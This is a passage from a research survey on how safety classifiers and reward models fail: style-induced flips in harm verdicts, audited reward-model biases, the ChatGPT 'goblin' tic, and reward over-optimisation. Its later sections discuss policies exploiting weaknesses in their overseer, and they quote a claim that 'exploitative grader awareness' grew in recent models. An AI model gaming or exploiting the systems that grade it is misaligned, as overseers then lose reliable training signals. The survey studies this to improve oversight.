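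In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) ran a smaller test with better checks. They had a language model rewrite 100 responses, half of them harmful, in three styles. People then labeled the new versions without seeing the old labels, and the two sets matched at least 99% of the time. When the responses read like stories, the classifier from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, missed 36% of the harmful ones, up from 12%. WildGuard missed 12%, up from 2%, while Llama Guard 3 did no worse than before. Bullet points made little difference to any of the four models tested.

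### Training guard models for consistency

Pinneri and Louizos also trained guard models to give paraphrases the same score. For a set of n paraphrases with scores p₁ to pₙ, they chose a target score t and adjusted the model to reduce

(1/n) Σ |pᵢ − t|

The method takes its training target from the model's own scores, so it needs no human labels. Using the average as the target is risky because a few high scores can raise it above the threshold for "safe". Suppose five paraphrases of a harmful response score 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.90 and 0.95. Their average is 0.52, so training towards it would teach the model to classify all five as safe.

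The researchers instead choose the target based on how the scores are spread. They convert each score p to log(p / (1 − p)), which stretches differences near 0 and 1, then check for a long tail on one side. If a few scores are much higher than the rest, as in the example, the target is the 25th percentile, here 0.25. If a few are much lower, it is the 75th percentile. If the spread is roughly even, it is the 40th percentile, which leans slightly towards "unsafe".

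The table shows the results. Accuracy is for human-labelled responses from BeaverTails.

| Guard model | Flip rate before | Flip rate after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 44.53% | 24.66% | 72.49% | 74.54% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 50.91% | 18.18% | 68.72% | 72.03% |
| Granite Guardian-8B | 27.87% | 9.14% | 80.77% | 82.89% |
| Granite Guardian-2B | 28.36% | 15.21% | 79.94% | 79.81% |
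| ShieldGemma-9B | 29.82% | 15.65% | 47.73% | 49.06% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 34.99% | 6.54% | 47.96% | 49.12% |

These flip rates are unweighted averages of the three groups. They fell by 58% on average, and accuracy improved in five of the six models. Training towards the average score also reduced flips, but it made the models more likely to label any response safe and slightly lowered their accuracy.

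ShieldGemma-2B shows that a guard model can be consistent but inaccurate. After training, it had the lowest flip rate of the six models, but it still got about half of the BeaverTails responses wrong. The method moves a model towards the verdict it already gives to most versions of a response, so if that verdict is wrong, training leads the model to make that mistake more consistently.

Pinneri and Louizos then tried styles that were not in this training, including legalese and pirate talk. Verdicts on confidently unsafe responses flipped less often in all six models than before training. But verdicts on confidently safe responses flipped more often in three of the six, so those models had become more likely to flag a harmless response because of its style. In the larger Granite Guardian, for example, the flip rate for safe responses rose from 18.90% to 26.85%.

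### Evidence for signals that people cannot see

Anyone can read a refusal, so refusal wording is an unendorsed signal rather than an imperceptible one. Feng and colleagues found that guard models rely on it because they already suspected this and had datasets that label refusals.

Research on prompt classifiers has also mostly found that they rely on features people can see. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested classifiers that detect harmful prompts from a language model's internal activity. They replaced the harmful content with something innocent but kept the sentence structure, turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The classifiers were right on more than 98% of the original prompts but called most of the innocent versions harmful. When the researchers reworded the innocent prompts, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%.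 The classifiers had relied on typical ways of phrasing a harmful request, which people can see when they compare the prompts.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, looked for shortcuts without guessing them first. Fomin trained similar classifiers on 18 datasets, then left out one dataset at a time and checked how much weight each feature kept:

retention = smallest value of (weight without one dataset / weight with all datasets)

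A feature that indicates attacks in general should keep most of its weight whichever dataset is left out. One feature kept only 3% of its weight when a particular dataset was left out, so its apparent link to attacks came almost entirely from that dataset. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 28% lost more than half their weight this way in one language model and 44% did in another.

A classifier given the same features correctly identified which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. Some of the clues, such as email formatting, are visible, but Fomin did not test whether people could recognise the rest. Removing the 14 suspect features from one classifier barely changed its performance, because other features carried much the same information.

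One plausible signal that people can't perceive is which model wrote a response. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that classifiers can very accurately identify which language model wrote a text. *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints* (2024) reports that people often can't tell machine-written text from human writing, but simple classifiers can, using statistics such as how often different parts of speech occur. If developers get harmless responses from one set of models and harmful ones from another, those statistics will also predict the harm label. Neither paper tested whether guard models use them.

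The paraphrase experiments may also have picked up some hidden signals. Readers can see both versions of a response but may be unable to say which difference changed the verdict. That would meet part of the definition of an imperceptible signal, but the experiments don't identify the pattern or show that it predicts harm in ordinary data. *Adversarial Tokenization* (2025) has the same limitation. It reports that a guard model's verdict can change while the visible text stays the same, which shows that the model is sensitive to deliberate manipulation, but not that it learned a hidden pattern from its training data.

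## Audits of what reward models respond to

A reward model scores a response without giving a reason. The score might be high because the response is accurate, because it is long, or because its wording has a feature that no reader would notice. To find out which, researchers have edited responses, scored every possible one-word answer, had language models guess the causes, and examined reward models' internal activity. Most of the signals they found are easy to see, but most of these methods can only find signals that a person or a language model can put into words.

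### Controlled edits to five reward models

*One Bias After Another* tested four reward models from near the top of a public leaderboard and an older one based on the language model DeBERTa. To test for most biases, it changed one property of a prompt or response and checked whether the model's choice changed.

One audit tested five reward models for length bias using school maths problems, because padding a solution doesn't make it less correct. A language model wrote a correct solution to each problem (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184 words) and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). A reward model that ignores length should choose the correct solution over the incorrect one just as often when it is padded. None of the five did. The DeBERTa model did no better than guessing on the normal solutions but usually chose the correct one when it was padded. Several of the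 newer models had the opposite bias, so a short wrong solution could beat a long right one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long responses, and seem to have overcorrected.

A simple correlation between length and score would not have revealed the overcorrection. On RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark, one of the overcorrected models still gave longer responses higher scores on average, with a correlation of 0.27. Long responses may be better for other reasons, so the correlation can be positive even if padding lowers the score.

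The test for overconfidence compared "The answer is" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". A reward model that can identify the correct answer should score it above a confident wrong one, even when the correct answer is hedged. Adding the hedge to the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. All five models also scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it.

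Results also varied by 2% to 28% depending on where the correct option appeared in a multiple-choice list. The DeBERTa model favoured the last option.

The sycophancy test used questions that the reward model had answered correctly and added a suggested answer to the user's message. Ideally, the model would agree with every right suggestion and no wrong ones.

| Reward model | Agreed with a wrong suggestion | Agreed with a right suggestion |
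|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |

The DeBERTa model's result is hard to interpret. A correct suggestion made it miss 40% of the questions it had just answered correctly, so it had probably guessed many of those answers. AllenAI-Llama-8B is a clearer case of sycophancy, because it nearly always accepted correct suggestions and accepted more than half of the wrong ones.

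### Which biases a linear correction removes

The researchers also tried to remove the biases without retraining. A reward model turns each response into a long list of numbers, h, and computes the score from it. The researchers averaged these lists for the padded solutions and for the concise ones. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is a direction p that represents padding. They then removed the part of h that lies along p:

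corrected h = h − α (p · h) p

The strength α was usually 1, which removes all of h's component along p. For example, if p is (0.6, 0.8) and h is (5, 5), then p · h is 7, and subtracting 7 times p from h leaves (0.8, −0.6).

The corrections worked fairly well for length, hedging and answer order. In the DeBERTa model, the correlation between score and length on RewardBench 2 fell from 0.61 to 0.07. The hedging bias shrank in all five models, and the order bias shrank in three. Average accuracy on the benchmark was 70.1% before the corrections and never fell below 69.3% after them.

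Correction did not work for sycophancy. Every correction that made a model agree less with wrong suggestions had a drawback, such as making it agree less with right ones. Inside the reward model, agreement with the user overlaps with signals useful for judging the answer.

A correction can remove useful information even when the bias is simple. In one test, the researchers added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and measured the correlation between the level the reward model preferred and whether the answer was correct. Removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork-Llama-8B. At half strength, the correction did not harm Skywork-Llama-8B.

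Whether a linear correction works depends on how the reward model represents a signal, which has little to do with whether people can see that signal. People can see both padding and flattery, but only the padding bias was easy to remove.

### Scores that follow one model's style

*One Bias After Another* also examines a signal that is much harder to see, which is how typical a response is of a particular language model. For each of ten language models m, the researchers calculated

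style(m) = log-probability per byte under m − median of the same quantity under the other nine

If a response is equally probable under all ten models, the result is 0. A positive result means the response is unusually typical of m. The researchers compared these values with the rewards for 4,800 responses written by 24 language models.

The average absolute correlation was between 0.08 and 0.12 for each of the five reward models. Every reward model also had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with the style of some individual language models. Squaring these correlations gives a rough estimate of the share of variation in reward rankings associated with style, which is about 1% on average and 4% to 16% in the strongest cases.

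The researchers did not rewrite responses in another model's style while keeping the content the same, so the correlations could reflect quality rather than style. A good reward model would show the same correlations if responses typical of one model are also better. The correlations remained significant when the researchers changed the details of the calculation, but those checks do not rule out this explanation.

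### Scoring every one-word answer

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as the response. A token is a word or fragment that a language model handles as a single unit. Because they scored every token, they did not have to choose in advance which properties to test. Reward models based on Google's Gemma have vocabularies of about 256,000 tokens, and those based on Meta's Llama 3 have about 128,000.

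Two reward models from the same developer ranked their vocabularies quite differently. The Gemma-based model put versions of "love" at the top and mostly slurs and words for violence at the bottom. The Llama-based one put "freedom" first and had mostly fragments of computer code at the bottom. Both gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, and the Llama-based model ranked "homosexuals" second to last in the whole vocabulary. The researchers suspect that such words appear in the training data mainly in responses that people rejected as unsafe.

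The researchers also checked whether reward models give higher scores to common words. In the simplest comparison, more frequent words scored significantly higher in all ten models when the question was about the "best" thing, in eight for the "greatest" and in seven for the "worst". Since positive words are common in English, the researchers repeated the analysis with each word's emotional tone held constant. The effect was then significant in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". The bias is therefore fairly well supported for the "worst" question and doubtful for the "best" one. It may come from the underlying language model, which gives common words a higher probability because it was trained to predict text.

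The method can find things nobody thought to look for, such as the low scores for minority groups. But a one-word answer has no formatting, hardly any length and no room for a pattern that builds up over several paragraphs. It also quickly becomes impossible to score every answer as length increases, since a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 16 billion two-token answers. Christian and colleagues instead searched for longer answers with high or low scores, and found similar patterns.

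### Values inherited from the base model

A follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), traced the difference between "love" and "freedom" to the language models that developers had turned into reward models. It used a list of words that psychologists had sorted into *agency*, such as "success" and "skills", and *communion*, such as "friends" and "relationships". Across 27 positive versions of the question, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based ones did. With 27 negative versions, such as "the worst thing ever", the pattern reversed. The differences were moderate, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

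The Llama and Gemma language models already differed in the same way before their developers trained them to follow instructions. Reward training multiplies each response's probability by e^(βr), where r is the response's reward and β is a constant, and then rescales the results. The researchers could therefore compare any two language models as if reward training had turned one into the other. If a word has probability p in Gemma and q in Llama, log q − log p shows how strongly that hypothetical reward would favour it.

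Words that neither model would ever use can have huge ratios, so the researchers weighted the difference by the average probability:

½ (p + q) × (log q − log p)

For example, a word that rises from a probability of 0.1 to 0.6 scores about 0.63. A junk token that rises from one in a billion to one in a million increases by a much larger factor but scores only about 0.000003. When the researchers compared a small Gemma model with a small Llama model, "Freedom" scored highest of all tokens and "Love" scored second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models.

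They then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using identical preference data and settings. The gap between the two families narrowed only during the first third of training. It took roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more to largely remove it, and even then reward models based on Qwen, a third family, still differed from both. Two published reward models trained on more than 630,000 pairs also still differed markedly. The method used to train those two deliberately preserved the base model's ability to generate text, which may have preserved its preferences too.

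Some of a reward model's preferences existed before it was trained on human choices, so an audit of the preference data alone would miss them.

### Automated searches

Language models can propose more candidate biases than a research team could list by hand. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model look through examples without seeing their labels and write each suspicious pattern as a line of code that returns true or false, such as a check for whether the response contains more than five list items. Software then keeps the rules that predict the label in two separate parts of the data. A language model edits the pattern out of some examples while trying to preserve their meaning, and the researchers measure how much the classifier's output changes.

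In a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the search kept ten patterns. The edits indicated that the language model BERT relied on nine of them and a similar model, RoBERTa, on six. One pattern raised the odds of its label about tenfold, but neither model relied on it.

Ravuru and Srivastava also applied the search to RewardBench 2 but did not test a reward model on it, so the results show which patterns separate preferred from rejected responses in the benchmark, not which ones reward models use. In the safety questions, apologetic refusals predicted the label almost perfectly, with an odds ratio of 161. Length, lists and headers were predictive in other parts. In the questions that require following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns reliably predicted the label. The researchers note that those questions may have no surface signal, or may have one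 that their rules can't express.

To test reward models, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model in *RewardExplainer* to suggest why a particular reward model had scored one of two responses higher, for instance because it breaks a process into steps. Another language model then adds that behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The suggestion passes if the lower score rises and the higher score falls. They used these results to train the first model further.

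Even after that, only 38% to 48% of its suggestions passed both tests, depending on the reward model and the version of the explainer. One version's suggestions correctly predicted which response the reward model preferred 92% of the time, but only 48% passed both tests, so an explanation can predict a reward model's choice without describing its cause.

From 50 pairs of responses, He and colleagues identified six likely biases in a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B:

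- repeating the same content at greater length
- more formal or technical wording
- restating details from the user's message
- mentioning related topics that the user did not ask about
- more assertive wording
- precise-looking statements of uncertainty.

Several of these are more specific than the properties researchers usually test by hand. For example, *One Bias After Another* found that reward models penalise "I'm not entirely sure", but RM-Mistral-7B appears to reward statements such as "with roughly 80–90% confidence". A single test of "uncertainty" could miss one of these effects. The differences in wording can also be very small. To illustrate assertive wording, He and colleagues change "You can expect" to "You should expect".

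### Internal features without a name

A sparse autoencoder, which Gorton and Lewis used on image classifiers, splits a model's internal activity into features that researchers can study separately. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) applies this method to four reward models. The researchers altered pairs of responses in ways meant to preserve their meaning, either by rewording them or by adding stock phrases about safety. For one reward model, which had been deliberately corrupted in training, they also used its hidden trigger. Because they kept only the cases where the reward model reversed a correct choice, the study reveals little about how often reversals happen in ordinary use.

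They attribute the reversals to "unstable features", a concept based on the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described. To look for these features, they trained a small classifier to distinguish altered pairs from the originals. For reworded pairs from a harmlessness dataset, the classifier was right 51% to 56% of the time using the reward model's raw activity, little better than guessing, and 92% to 95% of the time using the sparse autoencoder's features.

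The rewording changed the reward model's internal activity in a consistent way, but that change may not be why its choice reversed. GPT-4o did the rewording, so the classifier may have learned to recognise GPT-4o's style. Suppressing the features that the rewording had strengthened most gives better evidence. It restored the correct choice in about 26% to 44% of the reworded pairs, so at least some of these features affect the score.

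Suppressing these features also caused the four reward models to lose 8% to 23% of their correct choices on the unaltered pairs, and lowered one model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 83.0% to 59.6%. They may have been useful for ordinary judgements, as non-robust features are in images. But the procedure also replaces the original activity with the autoencoder's imperfect copy, which could account for some of the loss.

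Of these audit methods, this one comes closest to detecting a signal that nobody can describe, because it can number a feature without naming it. When the researchers traced the features back to the text, added phrases stood out clearly, but the influence of rewording was spread over many words. An imperceptible signal in text might be spread out in a similar way. However, the study does not show that these features predict human preferences in ordinary data, or that people would fail to see them.

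### Reasons written by judges

Judges that write out their reasons before giving a verdict can still reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) checked judges' reasons against reference explanations, which Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote from the correct verdict or from human reviewers' comments. Gemini then assessed whether the judge had identified the decisive difference between the two responses. In the paper's illustration, a user is upset about a failed presentation. The judge correctly prefers the kinder response, but gives the bullet points as its reason.

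The researchers call a correct verdict with mismatched reasons *spuriously correct*. They first compared two judges with almost the same accuracy:

| Benchmark | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Unsound reasons, Qwen3-14B | Unsound reasons, RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

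The last two columns are shares of the correct verdicts. Stronger models generally did better. When allowed to reason first, GPT-5 gave unsound reasons for 3% to 12% of its correct verdicts. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest rates, from 1.6% to 5.6%, but it had also written the reference explanations and done the grading. On a sample of 53 cases, its grades agreed well with human annotators' grades.

The difference between the two judges seems to matter in training. Lai and colleagues used each one to train a small policy. The reward rose in both cases, but the policy trained with RRM-32B became much worse on other benchmarks, while the one trained with Qwen3-14B improved. In another experiment, they trained Qwen3-14B itself as a judge and rewarded it only for correct verdicts. On HelpSteer3, its accuracy rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of unsound reasons rose from 40.0% to 46.9%.

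A mismatch does not show what the judge based its verdict on. The judge may have chosen the response for its bullet points, or it may have reached the verdict some other way and then written a poor explanation. There can also be more than one good reason to prefer a response. Likewise, a judge that writes about kindness may have been influenced by length. To test whether the bullet points mattered, a researcher would have to remove them and see whether the verdict changes.

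### Which of these signals people could perceive

The audits found signals that range from obvious to nearly invisible:

| Signal | What a reader could perceive |
|---|---|
| Length, lists and headers | Plain to see at a glance |
| Hedging, agreement with the user | Clear to anyone who reads the prompt and the response |
| Order of the answer options | Visible, but most readers would not think it relevant |
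| Slightly more formal or assertive wording | Visible, but easy to overlook |
| Preference for agency or communion words | Each word is visible, but the preference appears only across many scores |
| Preference for common words | Hard to notice in a long response |
| Style of a particular language model | Hard to notice or describe |
| "Unstable" internal features | Unknown |

Reward models' preferences for common words and for a particular model's style come closest to relying on features humans cannot perceive. Most people know that "friend" is a more common word than "felicity", but would hardly notice if the words in one 400-word response were slightly more common than those in another. Researchers have measured this preference only in one-word answers, so its effect on long responses is unknown. Style is a stronger candidate because researchers measured the preference for it in full-length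 responses, and classifiers can detect it very accurately. Readers might recognise some of it, such as a favourite opening phrase.

None of these audits tested whether people could predict the reward model's choice from the texts. The evidence is stronger for the visible signals, because researchers established the effects of length, hedging and agreement by changing them directly, while the evidence for style and common words is correlational.

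### Why unnamed signals go uncounted

Automated searches, like controlled edits, need a description of a signal before they can test it. *RewardExplainer* needs a sentence that another model can follow, and *UNMASK* needs a rule that a computer can run. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that *UNMASK* can't find biases about topic or style that no such rule can capture.

A signal made up of many tiny preferences is especially easy to miss. Suppose a reward model adds 0.02 points each time a response uses any of 400 slightly favoured words. A response with 50 more of these words than another scores one point higher, which raises the predicted chance that people prefer it from 50% to 73%. But replacing a single favoured word changes that chance by only half a percentage point. A researcher who tested the words one at a time would probably dismiss each one. The 400 words might also have nothing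 in common that would suggest testing them together.

Edits can also change more than intended, as Reber and colleagues found with film reviews. A language model that makes a response more formal may also change its average word frequency, which readers would not notice, and the researcher will attribute any rise in the score to formality even if word frequency caused it. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge this problem in their own edits and treat the measured effect as an upper limit on what each pattern contributes.

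Much of the part of a score that audits can't explain may reflect real differences in quality that are hard to summarise, and some of it is noise, so it can't all be counted as hidden signal. When a suggestion from *RewardExplainer* fails its tests, the cause of the score may be impossible to put into words, but the suggestion may also have been a poor guess or the rewrite may have been clumsy. These audits show that reward models rely on several visible signals that people would reject, but they don't set an upper limit on how much the models rely on signals that people cannot perceive.

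## The creature words in ChatGPT

Between November 2025 and April 2026, ChatGPT mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often, mostly in metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a training score that tended to be higher for responses containing such words. Audits of public reward models measure how scores respond to a signal, while this incident shows how training a model on such a score can affect a product.

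### From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5

After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its responses for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming.

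A few months later, OpenAI and its users noticed a larger increase with GPT-5.4. This time the company looked at which responses the words came from. One of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT, "Nerdy", came with instructions to use language playfully and enjoy the world's strangeness. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of mentions of "goblin", so the word appeared about 78 times as often per response with Nerdy as in the rest of ChatGPT.

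OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions fell. But GPT-5.5, which never had that personality, used creature words more than GPT-5.4 did, because its training had started before OpenAI found the cause. Employees noticed as soon as they tested it in Codex, the company's coding agent. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* shows that when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked GPT-5.5 to draw a unicorn in text characters, the result looked more like a goblin.

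As a stopgap, OpenAI instructed the model in Codex never to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, people noticed this instruction after GPT-5.5 came out, and the attention seems to have prompted OpenAI to publish its explanation the following week.

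### How OpenAI found the cause

The Nerdy instructions explain some of the playfulness, but not why mentions of creatures kept rising from one release to the next. OpenAI suspected the training, so it used Codex to compare responses written during training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other responses to the same task. The training score meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it was higher for the responses with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets audited.

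This comparison didn't isolate the mention of a goblin. Responses that mentioned one may also have been more playful in other ways, and the score may have rewarded that playfulness. What raised the scores hardly matters for drift, because the covariance formula from Shapira and colleagues doesn't depend on the cause. OpenAI did not publish the size of the score difference or say whether a reward model or a judge produced the score.

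OpenAI applied the score only when the Nerdy instructions were present. But it found that the use of creature words rose during training by nearly the same proportion without those instructions, though from a lower level. The same network produces both kinds of response, so adjusting its parameters for one kind can change the other.

The words could also spread through reused text. OpenAI trains its models partly on examples of good responses, some of them written by earlier models. Once creature words became more common, they got into the examples, and the next model learned to imitate them. A search of GPT-5.5's examples found many containing "goblin" or "gremlin". The search also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

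The parallel rise is good evidence that the habit spread during training on the score. The evidence on reuse is weaker because, although the words were in the examples, OpenAI reported no test of how much they added, such as training a model without them. The company has since dropped the score and filtered creature words out of its training data.

### How training amplifies a small preference

A short calculation shows how a mild preference in a score can turn into a strong habit. For a single prompt, let p₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives response y, p(y) the probability under the trained policy, and r(y) the score. Training maximises the average score minus the penalty for KL divergence from the starting model:

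Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) log[ p(y) / p₀(y) ]

Here β multiplies the penalty, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the starting model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives the solution and uses β in the same way. Shapira and colleagues use the inverse of this β.

Since r(y) equals β log e^(r(y)/β), the score can go inside the logarithm:

−β Σ p(y) log[ p(y) / (p₀(y) e^(r(y)/β)) ]

The values p₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) do not add up to one. Call their sum Z, and let p\*(y) = p₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z, which is a proper probability distribution. The expression then becomes

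β log Z − β KL(p ‖ p\*)

Z does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore p\*, which gives each response a probability proportional to p₀(y) e^(r(y)/β).

Suppose 1% of the starting model's responses contain a certain word, and these score 0.5 higher than the others, all else being equal. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a response containing the word by e^5, or about 148. The odds go from 1:99 to 148:99, so the word ends up in about 60% of responses.

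The table repeats the calculation for other bonuses. The middle column shows how strongly people would have to prefer responses with the word for a reward model to learn each bonus, according to the Bradley–Terry formula.

| Score bonus | People who prefer the response with the word | Responses with the word after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 2.7% |
| 0.25 | 56% | 11% |
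| 0.5 | 62% | 60% |
| 1 | 73% | 99.6% |

The policy stops at 60% because of the penalty. Going from 1% to 60% adds about 0.30 to the average score and incurs a penalty of about 0.21, for a net gain of about 0.09. Using the word every time would add about 0.50 but incur a penalty of 0.46, for a net gain of about 0.04.

Best-of-N selection can't increase the word's use as much, because it can only choose among responses the starting model has written. If N is 16, 85% of the time none of the 16 responses contains the word, so at most 15% of the selected responses can contain it.

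OpenAI has not published the numbers needed to check the formula against the incident, but the table suggests that a small bonus might have been enough. For a rare word, a bonus of 0.1 multiplies use by about 2.7, close to the rise in "goblin" after GPT-5.1.

The effect can also build up over several rounds of training, because the penalty measures only the distance from the model that began the current round. Suppose a word with a bonus of 0.1 begins in 0.1% of responses, and the developer starts each round from the model the previous round produced. After four rounds the word appears in 5.2% of responses, even though the penalty is equally strict in every round.

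The formula does not explain why the habit spread to other personalities, because it treats every prompt separately and so predicts no change on prompts where the score doesn't apply.

Shapira and colleagues also work out the smallest correction that stops a behaviour from becoming more common, which is to subtract a penalty from the score whenever the behaviour occurs. In the example, a penalty of 0.5 keeps the word at 1%. Applying the penalty requires a way to detect the behaviour, such as a text search for "goblin".

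### Reward over-optimisation

Training on an imperfect score can add a verbal tic, and past a certain point it can also make responses worse overall, which researchers call *reward over-optimisation*. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how this happens. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to label pairs of responses instead. They trained smaller reward models on those labels, then optimised policies against the smaller models.

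As optimisation went on, the large model's score first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's kept rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, they found that the large model's score followed

- d (a − b d) for best-of-N selection
- d (a − b log d) for reinforcement learning

where a and b depend on the smaller reward model. With best-of-N, for example, the score peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back where it started at d = a/b.

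Reward models with more parameters or more training data were less prone to over-optimisation. Larger policies gained less from the training but did not over-optimise more. The KL penalty had an effect similar to stopping training early. It did not improve the large model's score at a given distance from the starting model, although Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their settings.

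Random errors in the smaller models would not explain the fall. If a smaller model's score were the large model's score plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, half of every gain would be real, and further optimisation would be inefficient but would not cause a fall. The smaller models must have made errors of another kind. For example, a reward model might have learned that longer responses are better, which could be true of ordinary responses but not of extremely long ones.

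Later work has measured how much the amount of preference data helps. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Once K exceeds about log M, moving further from the starting model brings no more benefit and risks over-optimisation. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, so it raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. The formula fitted their results closely, explaining 97% to 99% of the variation.

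Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation trains the policy directly on preference pairs, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits methods of this type when GPT-4 judges quality. Correcting for length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

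### Whether a policy will exploit its overseer

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, generalizes from such failures to the many plans for making AI safe that use one model to train or check another. If the overseeing model's output is the training signal, training will reinforce any response that wrongly gets a high score. The trained model doesn't need to intend this, or even be very capable, because the training algorithm searches for high-scoring responses.

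The essay argues that the overseer will have exploitable weaknesses, because no machine-learning system that does a non-trivial task is known to have withstood a well-resourced attack. Its main example is KataGo, which plays the board game Go better than any person. FAR.AI's researchers trained an opponent with less than 14% of the computing power used for KataGo. The opponent won 97% of its games, even though Go programs learn by playing to win and so might be expected to be unusually hard to exploit. Reward models have also given high scores to gibberish.

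The risk depends on how developers use the overseer. The essay rates it high for training on a reward model and lower for a tool that only inspects the finished model, because training then doesn't directly reward fooling the tool. These ratings are the essay's judgement rather than measurements.

Newer models may also take account of how they are graded. A researcher quoted in *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems* says "exploitative grader awareness" increased over training in recent Anthropic models such as Mythos Preview.

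One reply in discussion of the essay is that only the final policy has to be good, because developers deploy the policy and not the reward model. A reward model can have countless weaknesses as long as it is accurate on the responses the current policy writes. If the policy starts to exploit a weakness, people will rate some of the bad responses, and their ratings will correct the reward model. On this view, a fragile reward model makes training more expensive, because it needs more human feedback, but not necessarily more dangerous.

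According to the essay, fresh feedback helps, but a policy may find weaknesses faster than people can correct them, or may learn to fool the people too. A central question in the disagreement is therefore how much feedback is enough. People may be able to provide enough if each correction also fixes many similar weaknesses, but they might not if they have to find almost every weakness separately.

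Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated rounds of feedback, again with a large reward model in place of people. In each of four rounds, they collected preferences on the latest policy's responses, trained a new reward model and optimised a policy against it. In the first round, quality collapsed when the policy moved far from the starting model, but by the fourth it no longer did. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained.

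The most reliable method was to restart each round from the original model and train the reward model on all the preferences collected so far. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the latest policy, a policy that had over-optimised badly often failed to recover, even with a newer reward model. These results support the reply only if developers are willing to discard a policy that has gone wrong.

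The experiments used small models, with at most 410 million parameters in the policy, and a simulated rater whose judgments didn't vary with fatigue or change over time. The slow growth that Aouad and colleagues found isn't conclusive either, because they chose the comparisons in advance, and feedback on the current policy's own responses may be worth more per comparison.

### The creature words as a test case

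The incident supports part of FAR.AI's argument. Training amplified a preference that nobody had meant to put in the score, and this did not require a clever policy. But unlike gibberish that a reward model scores highly, a goblin metaphor is playful, and the score was supposed to reward playfulness. Each response may have deserved its score, so adversarially training the reward model would not obviously have helped. The problem was how often the metaphors appeared, which scoring one response at a time can't measure.

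More human feedback could have strengthened ChatGPT's habit of using creature words. People who give feedback usually compare individual responses, and a rater who sees one goblin has little reason to mark the response down and might prefer it. OpenAI itself calls a single "little goblin" harmless, even charming, and it published a command for removing the Codex instruction against creatures, for users who wanted them back. OpenAI discovered the problem by counting words across many responses.

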